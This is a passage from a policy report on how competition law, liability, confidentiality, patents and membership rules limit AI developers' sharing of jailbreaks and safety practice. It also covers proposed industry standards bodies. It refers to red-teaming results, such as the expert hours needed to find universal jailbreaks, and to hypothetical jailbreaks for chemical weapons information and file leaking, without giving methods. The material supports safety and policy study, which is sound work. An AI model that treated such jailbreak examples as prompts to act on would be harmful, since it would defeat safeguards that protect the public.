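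A shared minimum safety standard can break competition law if companies reach an understanding not to exceed it. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for colluding with Daimler on technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. All three could clean the exhaust better than the law required, but they had let each other know that none would compete by doing so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The AI equivalent would be an understanding among developers that nobody needs to block more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts. The Commission did accept some of the car makers' cooperation, such as their work on a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid.

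A standard can also exclude competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, a 1988 US Supreme Court case, makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring had packed a standards meeting with supporters, who voted down a proposal to allow plastic conduit in an influential safety code. A jury found the steel conduit makers liable to a company that made plastic conduit. An AI standard could similarly exclude smaller providers through the cost of compliance. If a required classifier costs $200,000 a year to build and maintain, that comes to 0.02 cents per request for a company handling a billion requests a year, and two cents for one handling ten million.

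Developers can reduce both risks by setting a standard that specifies the result instead of the method, publishing it, and leaving everyone free to exceed it. Anthropic, as quoted in aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, has said that clearer antitrust rules would help show whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards.

### Agreeing to delay a release

If the same six developers agree that none of them will release a stronger model before March, customers lose a choice. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a plaintiff could describe such a commitment as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. An American court might then condemn it without fully examining its benefits. Article 101 is more explicit, because its list of prohibited agreements includes those that limit or control production or "technical development".

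An agreement may be unlawful even if its motive is good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument, because under the rule of reason courts consider only how an agreement affects competition. The EU's Court of Justice has sometimes accepted restrictions that serve a legitimate public aim, but it ruled in December 2023 that this exception doesn't cover agreements whose object is to restrict competition.

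The US government has also sued companies over joint work on a safety problem. In 1969 it accused the largest American car makers of conspiring to delay pollution controls by agreeing to share patents and agreeing on when to install the equipment. They settled without a trial. The AI proposal has the opposite aim, since its supporters want to delay a dangerous product rather than a protective one. A court would still have to decide whether the AI companies were sincere about the danger and whether a shorter delay would have been enough.

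The companies could argue that a delay helps competition by preventing a disaster that would destroy demand for everyone's models. This economic argument is serious but would be hard to prove in advance. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, concluded only that antitrust law "might" prevent a coordinated pause of the kind Anthropic had raised.

Each developer is free to delay its own model. A published promise to pause if competitors do the same is less clearly legal, because a competition authority could read it as an invitation to agree. Companies may also lobby together for a law that delays everyone's releases. If the government orders a delay, they can comply without agreeing with each other.

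### What existing protection covers

The strongest American protection for exchanges between companies is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It exempts companies from antitrust law when they share cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, and protects them from lawsuits over that sharing. It expressly does not permit them to exchange price or cost information, customer lists or plans for future competition.

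The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm a computer system or the information on it, which covers only some jailbreaks. A hidden instruction that makes an AI agent leak its user's files fits this definition well. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make nerve gas does not harm the computer system. A developer could argue that the jailbreak defeats a security control, but the Act defines such controls as protection for information systems. The Act also excludes actions that only violate a consumer terms-of-service agreement.

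Congress has extended the Act only until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. A defence bill passed by the House of Representatives would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI. The Act would still be about cybersecurity, so it wouldn't necessarily cover information about biological misuse. In the Senate, a vote to proceed to its own version of the bill failed in July, and debate had not begun by early November.

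The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for antitrust enforcement, issued general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. In February 2026 the Justice Department announced a joint inquiry into replacing them, and the agencies were still revising them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

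The old guidelines would not have reassured the largest AI developers much anyway. Their safety zone covered collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20 per cent of each affected market, as Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* explains. The Forum's members would almost certainly have exceeded that limit, though five start-ups with 2 per cent each would have qualified.

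| Source of protection | Status in November 2026 | Jailbreak and fix | Minimum safeguard | Delayed release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 Act | In force until 11 December | Yes, if the jailbreak threatens a computer system | No | No |
| Agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity sharing | In place; update under consideration | Probably, for technical threat information | No | No |
| 2000 collaboration guidelines | Withdrawn | No longer | No longer | No longer |
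| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | In force | Partly, within a joint research project | Partly, for the body that writes the standard | Probably not |
| Banks–Schiff bill | Proposed | Yes, for the dangers it lists | Apparently not | Apparently not |

The research Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the agencies, it also limits damages to the plaintiff's actual loss, rather than the usual three times that loss. It gives similar protection to standards bodies but not to the companies that take part in them.

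Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an AI-specific exemption. It would let companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that the proposal had become part of an annual defence bill. The exemption would close the 2015 Act's gap on biological jailbreaks. However, Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, considered AI legislation unlikely to pass before the end of the year.

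### The dispute over an exemption

Developers disagree on whether they need more protection. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. He wrote that the US government would have to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

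Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that he cited airlines as a precedent. He gave no details of the work, according to the Greek site Infocom, so outsiders can't check whether it needs a waiver.

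Lehane and Amodei disagree less than it seems. If the companies are exchanging jailbreaks and test methods, Lehane is probably right. But Amodei also wanted the industry to slow down, and he has good reason to ask for protection for an agreement on pace. The word "conversations" covers both kinds of exchange, but a conversation about release dates can be evidence of an unwritten agreement.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion and not naming Anthropic, called for deep suspicion of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they were asking for barriers against new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with these companies, so it has an interest in the outcome,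 but his worry applies to any small firm that would have to follow an agreement it had no part in.

The Justice Department was more open to discussion. On 17 September Stanley Woodward, who now heads its antitrust work, said the government was considering updating its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern, and that none had asked for a meeting. In April Omeed Assefi, then the acting antitrust chief, had said that his team was monitoring information sharing in AI, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He declined to comment specifically on the joint work against Chinese copying.

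That seems to have changed within three weeks. On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. This is much broader than Amodei's "narrow waiver".

Outside experts mostly oppose an antitrust exemption. According to Mondaq's analysis, Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argues that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, also sees more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

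*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports anonymous answers from a panel of antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most rejected a formal antitrust exemption, though many wanted guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that weighing safety against lost competition was beyond the antitrust agencies' expertise, and that the *Professional Engineers* case arguably ruled it out.

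Several panellists recommended seeking a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it would currently challenge a proposed arrangement. The FTC can give a similar advisory opinion. Such a letter could settle most doubts about exchanging jailbreaks. It would give companies less assurance about agreeing to delay a release, because states and private plaintiffs could still sue, although a court may find the agencies' reasoning persuasive. Only a statute or a government order would give companies much security for an agreed delay.

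The Frontier Model Forum has asked Congress for clear guidance on antitrust and export-control law but has not taken a position on an exemption. Meserole, who made the request in June, said he was not advocating any specific policy and noted that the Forum has a rule against lobbying. He said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

Separately from antitrust law, American export controls can require a licence before a company sends certain technical information abroad or gives it to a foreign employee in the United States. A set of test questions on growing a dangerous pathogen might contain such information. The rules generally don't apply to published material, so a company could need a licence to send a document privately to an engineer in Paris but not to post it online, even though posting it is riskier if it would help attackers.

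### Warnings that become evidence

Lawyers may advise against sharing even when competition law allows it. Suppose A's warning about the security-drill jailbreak reaches B on 3 March, but B's safety team has a backlog and sets the warning aside. In June a criminal uses the same jailbreak to attack a hospital, and the hospital sues B. The hospital's lawyers can ask for B's correspondence and find that B had known about the weakness for three months. The message could also cause trouble for A, because it shows when A learned about the flaw in its own model.

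Courts have not settled when a developer is liable for a criminal's misuse of its model, so nobody can say how much the warning would add to B's risk. But it could help a plaintiff prove negligence and, in some cases, win punitive damages. Under American evidence rules, a hospital suing B generally can't use a repair that B made after the attack to prove that B was negligent before it, but this protection doesn't cover a warning that B received before the attack.

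Avoiding warnings also carries legal risk. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held a tugboat company liable for cargo lost in a storm because its boats had no working radios to receive weather reports. The court rejected the excuse that most other tugs had none either. A developer that refused to join a free exchange for sharing jailbreaks might face a similar argument.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives European companies a new reason for caution. It covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people will not have to prove negligence, and courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A company that left safety warnings unanswered could therefore hurt its defence by disclosing them, and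 could hurt it more by withholding them.

Companies could reduce the risk by recording what they do with each warning. If B had noted on 4 March that the jailbreak failed on its model, the same correspondence would help its defence. Keeping these records takes staff time, and many minor reports would make it harder. An exchange that rates severity well therefore also limits its members' legal exposure.

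Sharing a report can also start a legal deadline for the company that receives it. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, and a company may discover one by reading another developer's message and then searching its own logs. The Frontier Model Forum expects companies to respond rationally by limiting what they share. One solution would be to start the deadline only when a company has confirmed the incident on its own systems, with a time limit for checking.

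### Customers' data and trade secrets

The most useful record of an attack is often a real conversation, which may contain a patient's history or a bank's source code. The developer may have promised a business customer not to disclose such material, and EU data-protection law restricts sharing personal information even for a good purpose. The 2015 Act requires American companies to remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. A's staff can replace names and write a similar prompt, but small changes in wording may stop a jailbreak from working, so they have to test the cleaned version before sending it.

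A company can protect a filter's training data or settings as a trade secret only while it takes reasonable steps to keep them confidential. It keeps that protection if it shares them under a confidentiality agreement, but loses it if it publishes them. Sharing also creates a risk for the recipient. If the recipient later builds a similar filter from its own research, the company that shared the design may suspect copying, and the recipient will need dated records to show how it developed the filter. Some companies may therefore prefer not to see a rival's design at all.

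For commercial reasons, companies are more willing to describe a jailbreak than to hand over the classifier that stops it, because a jailbreak is usually an outsider's trick and not part of the company's product.

### What a patent pool opens up

If the inventor of a safeguard has patented the method, another developer may infringe the patent even by rebuilding the safeguard from a public paper. Free software can solve this problem if its licence also covers patents. Apache 2.0, the licence for gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral, grants rights to the patents that contributors hold on their contributions.

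The Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL) tries to solve this problem for a group of companies by having members license certain patents on foundation models and supporting software to each other. Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft were the founding board members. eBay and TD Bank Group joined as board observers, and Block and Figma as ordinary members. Canon later joined as an observer, which SAIL said raised the number of patent families linked to members from 33,000 to more than 62,000. That figure includes all kinds of patents that members own, so it doesn't show how many concern AI, let alone safety.

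According to a Mondaq article, any company that isn't a "restricted" entity can apply to join the pool if it accepts the agreement. Membership costs $25,000 a year at every level, though early-stage companies may get a discount. That fee is 5 per cent of a start-up's revenue if it earns $500,000 a year, but a negligible share of Microsoft's.

Suppose the start-up wanted to copy the probe-and-classifier filter that Anthropic described in its papers.

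| What the start-up needs | Does SAIL membership provide it? |
|---|---|
| Permission to use members' patented methods in or around a foundation model | Yes, if the agreement covers those patents |
| Permission to use patents of companies outside the pool | No |
| Anthropic's source code, training data and trade secrets | No |
| A filter designed for one field, such as medical advice | Possibly not, because the licence excludes domain-specific implementations |
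| Engineers who can build and maintain the filter | No |

Three of the Forum's members, Amazon, Google and OpenAI, were not among the participants named by mid-July, so joining would not have given the start-up a licence to their patents. The start-up would also have to put its own relevant patents into the pool. This would not affect a company with no such patents, but a small company whose only valuable asset is a patented safeguard would be licensing it to Microsoft and Meta in return for permissions it may never need.

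SAIL therefore makes less safety practice available than one would expect from its patent count. It removes one legal reason for a company not to use a method it already understands. Patents are probably not the main obstacle for most small providers, and they might do more good by spending the fee on testing a free classifier.

### A company without a lawyer

Small companies often face less antitrust risk than large ones but pay more for the legal advice to confirm it. The European Commission generally does not consider an agreement between competitors a significant restriction of competition if their combined share of any affected market is no more than 10 per cent, unless the agreement's object is to restrict competition. Several small developers who share jailbreaks with each other should be well within this limit. Their managers may not know that, and a warning about triple damages or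 a fine of 10 per cent of worldwide turnover may deter them from sharing.

Legal advice costs roughly the same whatever the client's size. If an outside lawyer needs 40 hours to review a new information-sharing arrangement and charges $600 an hour, the bill is $24,000. A large developer has lawyers on staff and will rely on their advice hundreds of times. A start-up might share only two jailbreaks a year, so the advice would cost $12,000 per jailbreak in the first year. It could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter instead, but it would need a lawyer to prepare the request.

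Liability and confidentiality are also bigger problems for small companies. A single lawsuit could bankrupt a small company even if it won, and it may have nobody to decide whether a customer's contract allows an engineer to forward a transcript. Large customers usually write those contracts, so the terms are likely to be strict. Trade-secret claims are a similar threat, because a team of three rarely keeps the records it would need to prove that it did its work independently.

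Reporting duties are the main exception, because most small providers fall below the computing thresholds for the heaviest ones.

An exchange could do much of this legal work for its members by giving them all the same confidentiality agreement and a reporting form with no field for prices, customers or launch dates. It could also employ one person to check each report before it goes out. A small company that joined could avoid most of the legal work that took the Forum's members about a year.

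## Who may join the exchanges, and who sets their rules

A small company can join some of these exchanges by filling in a form, but the Frontier Model Forum, which handles the most sensitive material, admits only companies that build frontier models. Members and sponsors also usually write the rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another body to set safety standards for frontier developers, and the head of one smaller developer has called it a cartel.

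### Terms of entry

The table includes MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for its tests of computing speed. It also runs AILuminate, a benchmark that grades how chatbots respond to hazardous requests.

| Body | Who is eligible | Fee | Voting rights | Small model developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Companies that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and contribute to joint work | No published figure | Member companies govern it | None |
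| Open Secure AI Alliance | Industry, researchers and government partners, after vetting | None stated | None stated | Mistral, Cohere, Reflection AI |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Anyone may contribute; companies can also become sponsors | Free for contributors; sponsors pay | Sponsors sit on the governing board | Cohere, a founding sponsor |
| MLCommons | Companies, universities and individuals | Companies pay dues; academics can usually join free | Working groups try to reach consensus | Unclear, though it has tested models from Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI |

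The Forum set out its membership conditions in its launch statement of July 2023. The Open Secure AI Alliance sends applicants to an enrolment page at the Linux Foundation, and there is no mention of dues or votes on its site. A start-up should ask about both before it joins, because many Linux Foundation projects reserve board seats for the companies that pay the most.

Three of the four bodies are therefore open to small developers in principle. Those three publish most of their output, so a company that stays out loses less. The Forum is the hardest to join, and it is the only one with a standing confidential exchange of jailbreaks between frontier developers.

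### How each test keeps companies out

A rule that members must work at the frontier excludes more companies as the frontier moves. A developer whose model matched the best in January may be well behind by December, although its product is no less safe and it faces just as many attackers. Capability isn't the Forum's only condition. xAI sells a frontier model and has published a safety framework, but it isn't a member. It may never have applied, or the existing members may have doubted its commitment to safety, which is much harder to measure than capability.

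Small companies also have trouble showing that they have something to contribute. In the earlier example of 100 attack types, a newcomer that knew ten added only about one to the pool, but this assumes its ten were drawn at random. If the other six companies knew none of them, they would gain all ten.

Language is one area where a small company could know such things. Mistral's classifier caught harmful requests much less reliably in Indonesian than in English, and many Indian languages get less attention from American safety teams than Hindi does. An Indian developer that kept a record of the Tamil or Marathi requests that got past its filters would have something worth trading. Few developers seem to have organised this knowledge yet. *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) quotes Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complaining that India had not produced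 a single AI safety benchmark.

Security checks are reasonable, since a jailbreak shared with a careless company may soon reach attackers. An exchange will want to know who can open the material, whether the company logs each access, and what happens when an employee leaves. A large developer has a department for this, but in a safety team of three, the person who reads the jailbreaks may also administer the server and review the logs, which makes the security checks harder to pass. The exchange could lower this barrier by letting small members test their models against the jailbreaks on the exchange's machines, without taking a copy.

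Nationality can matter even where no rule mentions it. The Forum's launch terms did not restrict membership by nationality, but all six members have American parent companies. Besides export controls, foreign reporting laws can make members of an exchange wary of sharing with companies abroad. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report security flaws in those products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. It is uncertain whether a jailbreak counts as such a flaw, but the possibility might discourage an American developer from sharing one with a Chinese company.

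Microsoft has faced this problem in ordinary software security, where it gives security firms early notice of flaws so that they can prepare defences. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese firm for leaking some of this information. In 2025, after suspicions of another leak, it stopped sending sample attack code to firms in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. Those firms still got a general written description when Microsoft released the fix. An AI exchange could likewise admit some members but give them less detail.

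### Chinese developers

No Chinese developer belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Its members have used their exchange to detect copying by Chinese companies, so a Chinese member would receive detection methods aimed partly at its own industry. Cooperating on measurement was evidently easier than sharing secrets. When MLCommons, an American-based body that develops AI benchmarks, started in 2020, Alibaba had a seat on its founding board, beside Google and Nvidia.

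Inside China, developers share practice through documents that industry bodies, standards committees and research institutes publish.

| Document | Who produced it | What another developer can use |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Commitments (December 2024) | The AI Industry Alliance of China, with 17 companies including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu | A short list of duties, such as testing by attack before release, protecting data, and being open about a model's limits |
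| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024; second version 2025) | A national committee for cybersecurity standards | A catalogue of risks, with technical and organisational measures for each |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (July 2025) | Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI | Thresholds for extreme risks, and a response for each level |

The third document is closest to an American safety framework. It sets two thresholds for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A model below the "yellow line" can go through normal release procedures. If a model crosses that line, the developer should add mitigations and limit who can use it. If it crosses the "red line", the developer should stop development or deployment. A small company anywhere can copy this structure, though it would still have to choose the tests.

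The December 2024 commitments resemble the Seoul commitments and have the same weakness, which is that a company can sign without showing what it does. Three Chinese developers, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI, also signed at Seoul or soon afterwards. None of their frameworks appeared in METR's latest comparison, and SemiAnalysis found published safety results for very few models from large Chinese developers, so signing seems to have had little effect on disclosure so far.

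Some Chinese developers have nevertheless released mitigations that anyone can use. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team published Qwen3Guard, a family of free safety classifiers that covers 119 languages and dialects. It sorts content into safe, controversial and unsafe, so each service can choose whether to block controversial content. One version checks an answer as the model writes it, like the output filter in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Qwen3Guard may be the first alternative to try for a company whose users write in a language that Shieldstral handles badly.

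DeepSeek described its filter in a paper in *Nature* the same month. The service first checks each user request against a list of risky keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to a language model along with written safety rules. DeepSeek published the prompt for that step. The two stages are cruder than Anthropic's, but a small team could probably rebuild them within days.

Chinese and American developers thus learn from each other's open releases, but they mostly don't share warnings about new attacks with each other. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. A warning sent through it would reach a developer only if the developer's government passed it on. Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the Indian government's IndiaAI Mission, objected that India and other countries must also take part in the consultations that lead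 to safety rules, Ayush reported.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI. According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), he wanted to model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, instead of creating a new federal agency. The body would test the most powerful models before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money because the body would need a lot of computing power and highly paid experts.

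His post left open whether the government would take part. Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ* reports that he mentioned both a public-private partnership and a self-regulatory body. Nine days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that industry and the administration could soon agree on something like FINRA.

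The White House drafted an executive order for a joint body, but it stalled. Stan attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. 李 adds in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had opposed it publicly. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find a consensus within the industry before the government became involved.

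Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already talking before Dario Amodei called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on Hassabis's idea for a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The details come from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September. The companies provisionally named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which is easy to confuse with SAFE, the incident exchange proposed by the Open Secure AI Alliance.

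Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists four tasks planned for the Authority: supporting outside organisations that test models before release, writing guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, setting qualifications for independent auditors, and defining what the laboratories' voluntary commitments mean in practice. The last could help other developers most. If the Authority decided, for example, which tests a company must run before claiming to have looked for biological risks, a smaller developer could follow the same procedure instead of devising its own.

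The working group hadn't decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. CAISI, the government's testing centre, already tests models, but some members doubted that it had the resources to do so thoroughly.

The reported scope is odd for a body concerned with the most capable models. 李 writes that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to fall under the first round of evaluations, though they could later if their models reach the required capability. The Authority would write the benchmarks that determine whether they do. The companies had not decided who could join, so a developer might have to follow rules it had no vote on.

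The candidates for senior posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Few people with the necessary expertise are also independent. Among the possible scientific advisers, Beth Barnes runs METR, which might need the Authority's approval as an auditor, and Paul Christiano advises CAISI and had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. The companies had not yet contacted everyone on the list.

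FINRA has powers and restraints that the reported plan lacks.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join | By law, nearly all brokers that deal with the public | Not settled |
| Government oversight | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and can review its penalties | None |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not stated |
| Small firms | Three reserved seats on the board | Nothing reported |
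| Funding | Fees from the firms it oversees | Probably industry |

A broker that FINRA expels can no longer do business with the public, so it has a strong reason to obey. A developer that left the new Authority could apparently continue to sell its models. Without legal backing, the Authority would depend on customers, insurers or governments to require developers to have its approval. If they did, approval could become nearly compulsory for small companies, even though no regulator would have to agree to the terms.

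The companies hoped to open the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By 4 December none of them seems to have announced a launch, and no major news organisation had reported one.

The White House accord of 29 September covers some of the same matters. Its six signatories, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, according to Press Trust of India's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026). After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that each would hire an external auditor by the end of the month and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The signatories will therefore choose their auditors before the Authority can say who is qualified. No smaller developer has signed the accord,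 but the methods of the signatories' auditors may become the model for all other developers.

### Gomez's case against the large laboratories

In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published by Cohere a day after Amodei's essay, Cohere's Aidan Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails and asks who will write them and whose interests they will protect. He thinks a few dominant companies could use public fear to gain exemptions from competition law, set standards that suit themselves, and control how fast everyone else may move.

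The first of his two historical examples is credit rating. In 1975 the SEC recognised three credit-rating agencies for use in its capital rules and published no criteria by which others could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were again only three, and they went on to give top ratings to mortgage securities that failed in the financial crisis. His account simplifies the history slightly, because the SEC recognised several more agencies in between and mergers brought the number back to three. The agencies were also paid by the companies whose securities they rated, which probably distorted the ratings more than the small number of agencies did. That makes the comparison more worrying for the Authority, which would presumably take money from the laboratories while setting their auditors' qualifications.

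His other example is the exemption from competition rules that the European Commission granted the car industry in 1985. Car makers had argued that they needed control over who could sell and service vehicles because vehicles were complex and safety-critical. But European law later required manufacturers to give independent garages technical repair information. Under a similar duty in AI, smaller providers obliged to install a standard safeguard would also get the instructions for it.

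Gomez's alternative is less developed than his objection. He told an investment conference in Toronto that answers should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry, and he praised Trump's opposition to self-regulation (Karadeglia and Lord (2026), in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). But the Trump administration's draft order for a public-private body had stalled, so opposing the industry plan could leave the United States with neither.

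Other critics share parts of his case. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, argues that heavy rules would burden new companies more than rich, established ones. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum complained instead that companies and politicians sometimes respond to public worry by founding another organisation, which may not solve the problem.

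Some smaller developers fear the reverse. Ganesh Gopalan runs Gnani.ai, an Indian company that competes with global firms. Speaking about a framework for India, he told Press Trust of India that global frontier models should be subject to the same rules as Indian ones. He sees a risk that domestic companies will face duties that their larger foreign rivals escape.

Cohere belongs to two of the bodies in the first table and signed the Paris Call. Its experience suggests that smaller developers can join the bodies that publish their work, but that the largest developers reserve their confidential exchange, and perhaps now the drafting of standards, for themselves.

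### Three replies

Defenders of a small membership can argue that the most serious risks come from frontier models. This summer's break-ins support that argument, since OpenAI and Anthropic developed the models responsible. Smaller companies' models are usually less capable of such attacks.

This is a good reason to place the heaviest duties on frontier developers, but a weaker reason to keep the resulting knowledge among them. Open-weight models tend to catch up with an earlier frontier after some months, and any company that offers an adapted version then needs defences that the largest developers had already worked out. Current membership also doesn't closely follow capability. xAI is outside the Forum, and the Authority's first round would reportedly leave out Meta.

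Another reply is that small groups keep secrets better. Suppose each member has a 1 per cent chance a year of leaking what it receives, independently of the others. With six members, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 6 per cent. With 120 members, the number in the Open Secure AI Alliance last August, it is about 70 per cent. No leak from the Forum's exchange is publicly known, although one could have happened without becoming public.

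However, the calculation assumes that all material is equally sensitive and goes to everyone. Lantern circulates account details of suspected child abusers among 31 companies. After leaks, Microsoft kept its early-warning programme going by giving some firms less information. The Forum could likewise send a working jailbreak to six companies and a description of the fix to sixty. Secrecy is therefore a better reason to restrict particular documents than to limit membership to six. The Forum seems to accept this in principle, since it has said it will try sharing with non-members.

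A small group can still share the standards it writes by publishing them. The Forum has done this with its briefs, technical reports and draft scale for rating jailbreaks, and the two open alliances also publish their guidance and proposals. But the Forum has withheld its guidance on dual-use prompts. Judging by this record, outsiders can expect to receive scales, definitions and general advice, and to wait longer for material close to an actual attack or defence.

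Publishing a standard also doesn't help developers who can't afford to meet it. If the Authority required 20 days of expert testing for every release, a small developer could read the rule for free and still be unable to comply. Small developers would need a say while the rule was still a draft. FINRA has to submit most rule changes to the SEC, which publishes them for comment before deciding whether to approve them. The Authority, however, would apparently be free to ignore any comments it received.

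International critics want governments to take over this role. In September, Singapore joined more than 20 countries and the EU in calling for binding government oversight of frontier models in place of corporate self-regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that companies and countries cannot share information and report incidents through ad hoc arrangements. A UN framework could include developers from countries that no American exchange would admit, but governments would take years to negotiate one and would bring their own rivalries to it.

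The Authority's founders could address much of Gomez's objection sooner and with little difficulty. They could publish the membership criteria before choosing members, charge fees in proportion to revenue, and reserve board seats for small developers, as FINRA does for small brokers. The EU's Signatory Taskforce already includes small companies alongside the largest ones.

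## What a smaller provider can do with shared practice

Even if every exchange admitted a small company, it would still have to turn what it learned into safeguards that work on its own model. That takes engineers, examples and computing power. If the company also lets others download its model, they can remove most of those safeguards.

### Effort and the strength of safeguards

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures a safeguard by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. On biological misuse, the experts broke the earlier system in 10 minutes because a publicly known method still worked. The later system took them more than seven hours and required a new method. The experts have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested.

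In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies gave a similar range of attack times for different providers' latest models, from about 30 minutes to about five hours. His team took around five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and around ten minutes for other harmful requests. He calls attack time a rough measure, and it also depends on his team's skill.

More capable models were hardly any safer in a public attack competition, where differences in general capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how often attacks succeeded (R² = 0.097). UK AISI attributes most of the variation to the effort and money each company put into its defences, and to its choice of which systems to protect. A small company therefore can't count on getting better safeguards by switching to a better base model.

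The institute doesn't name the companies or give their size, so its figures can't show that small developers do worse. The Future of Life Institute's index does name companies, and scores them on a scale from 0 to 4.3. In July 2026, Anthropic scored 2.66 overall, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while Z.ai scored 0.88, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33. But Alibaba Cloud scored only 0.87 and xAI 0.65, and neither is short of money. The index relies on what companies disclose, so a developer that publishes little can score badly even if its internal practices are good. Lack of staff and lack of interest probably each explain part of the gap.

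### Two open-weight models under test

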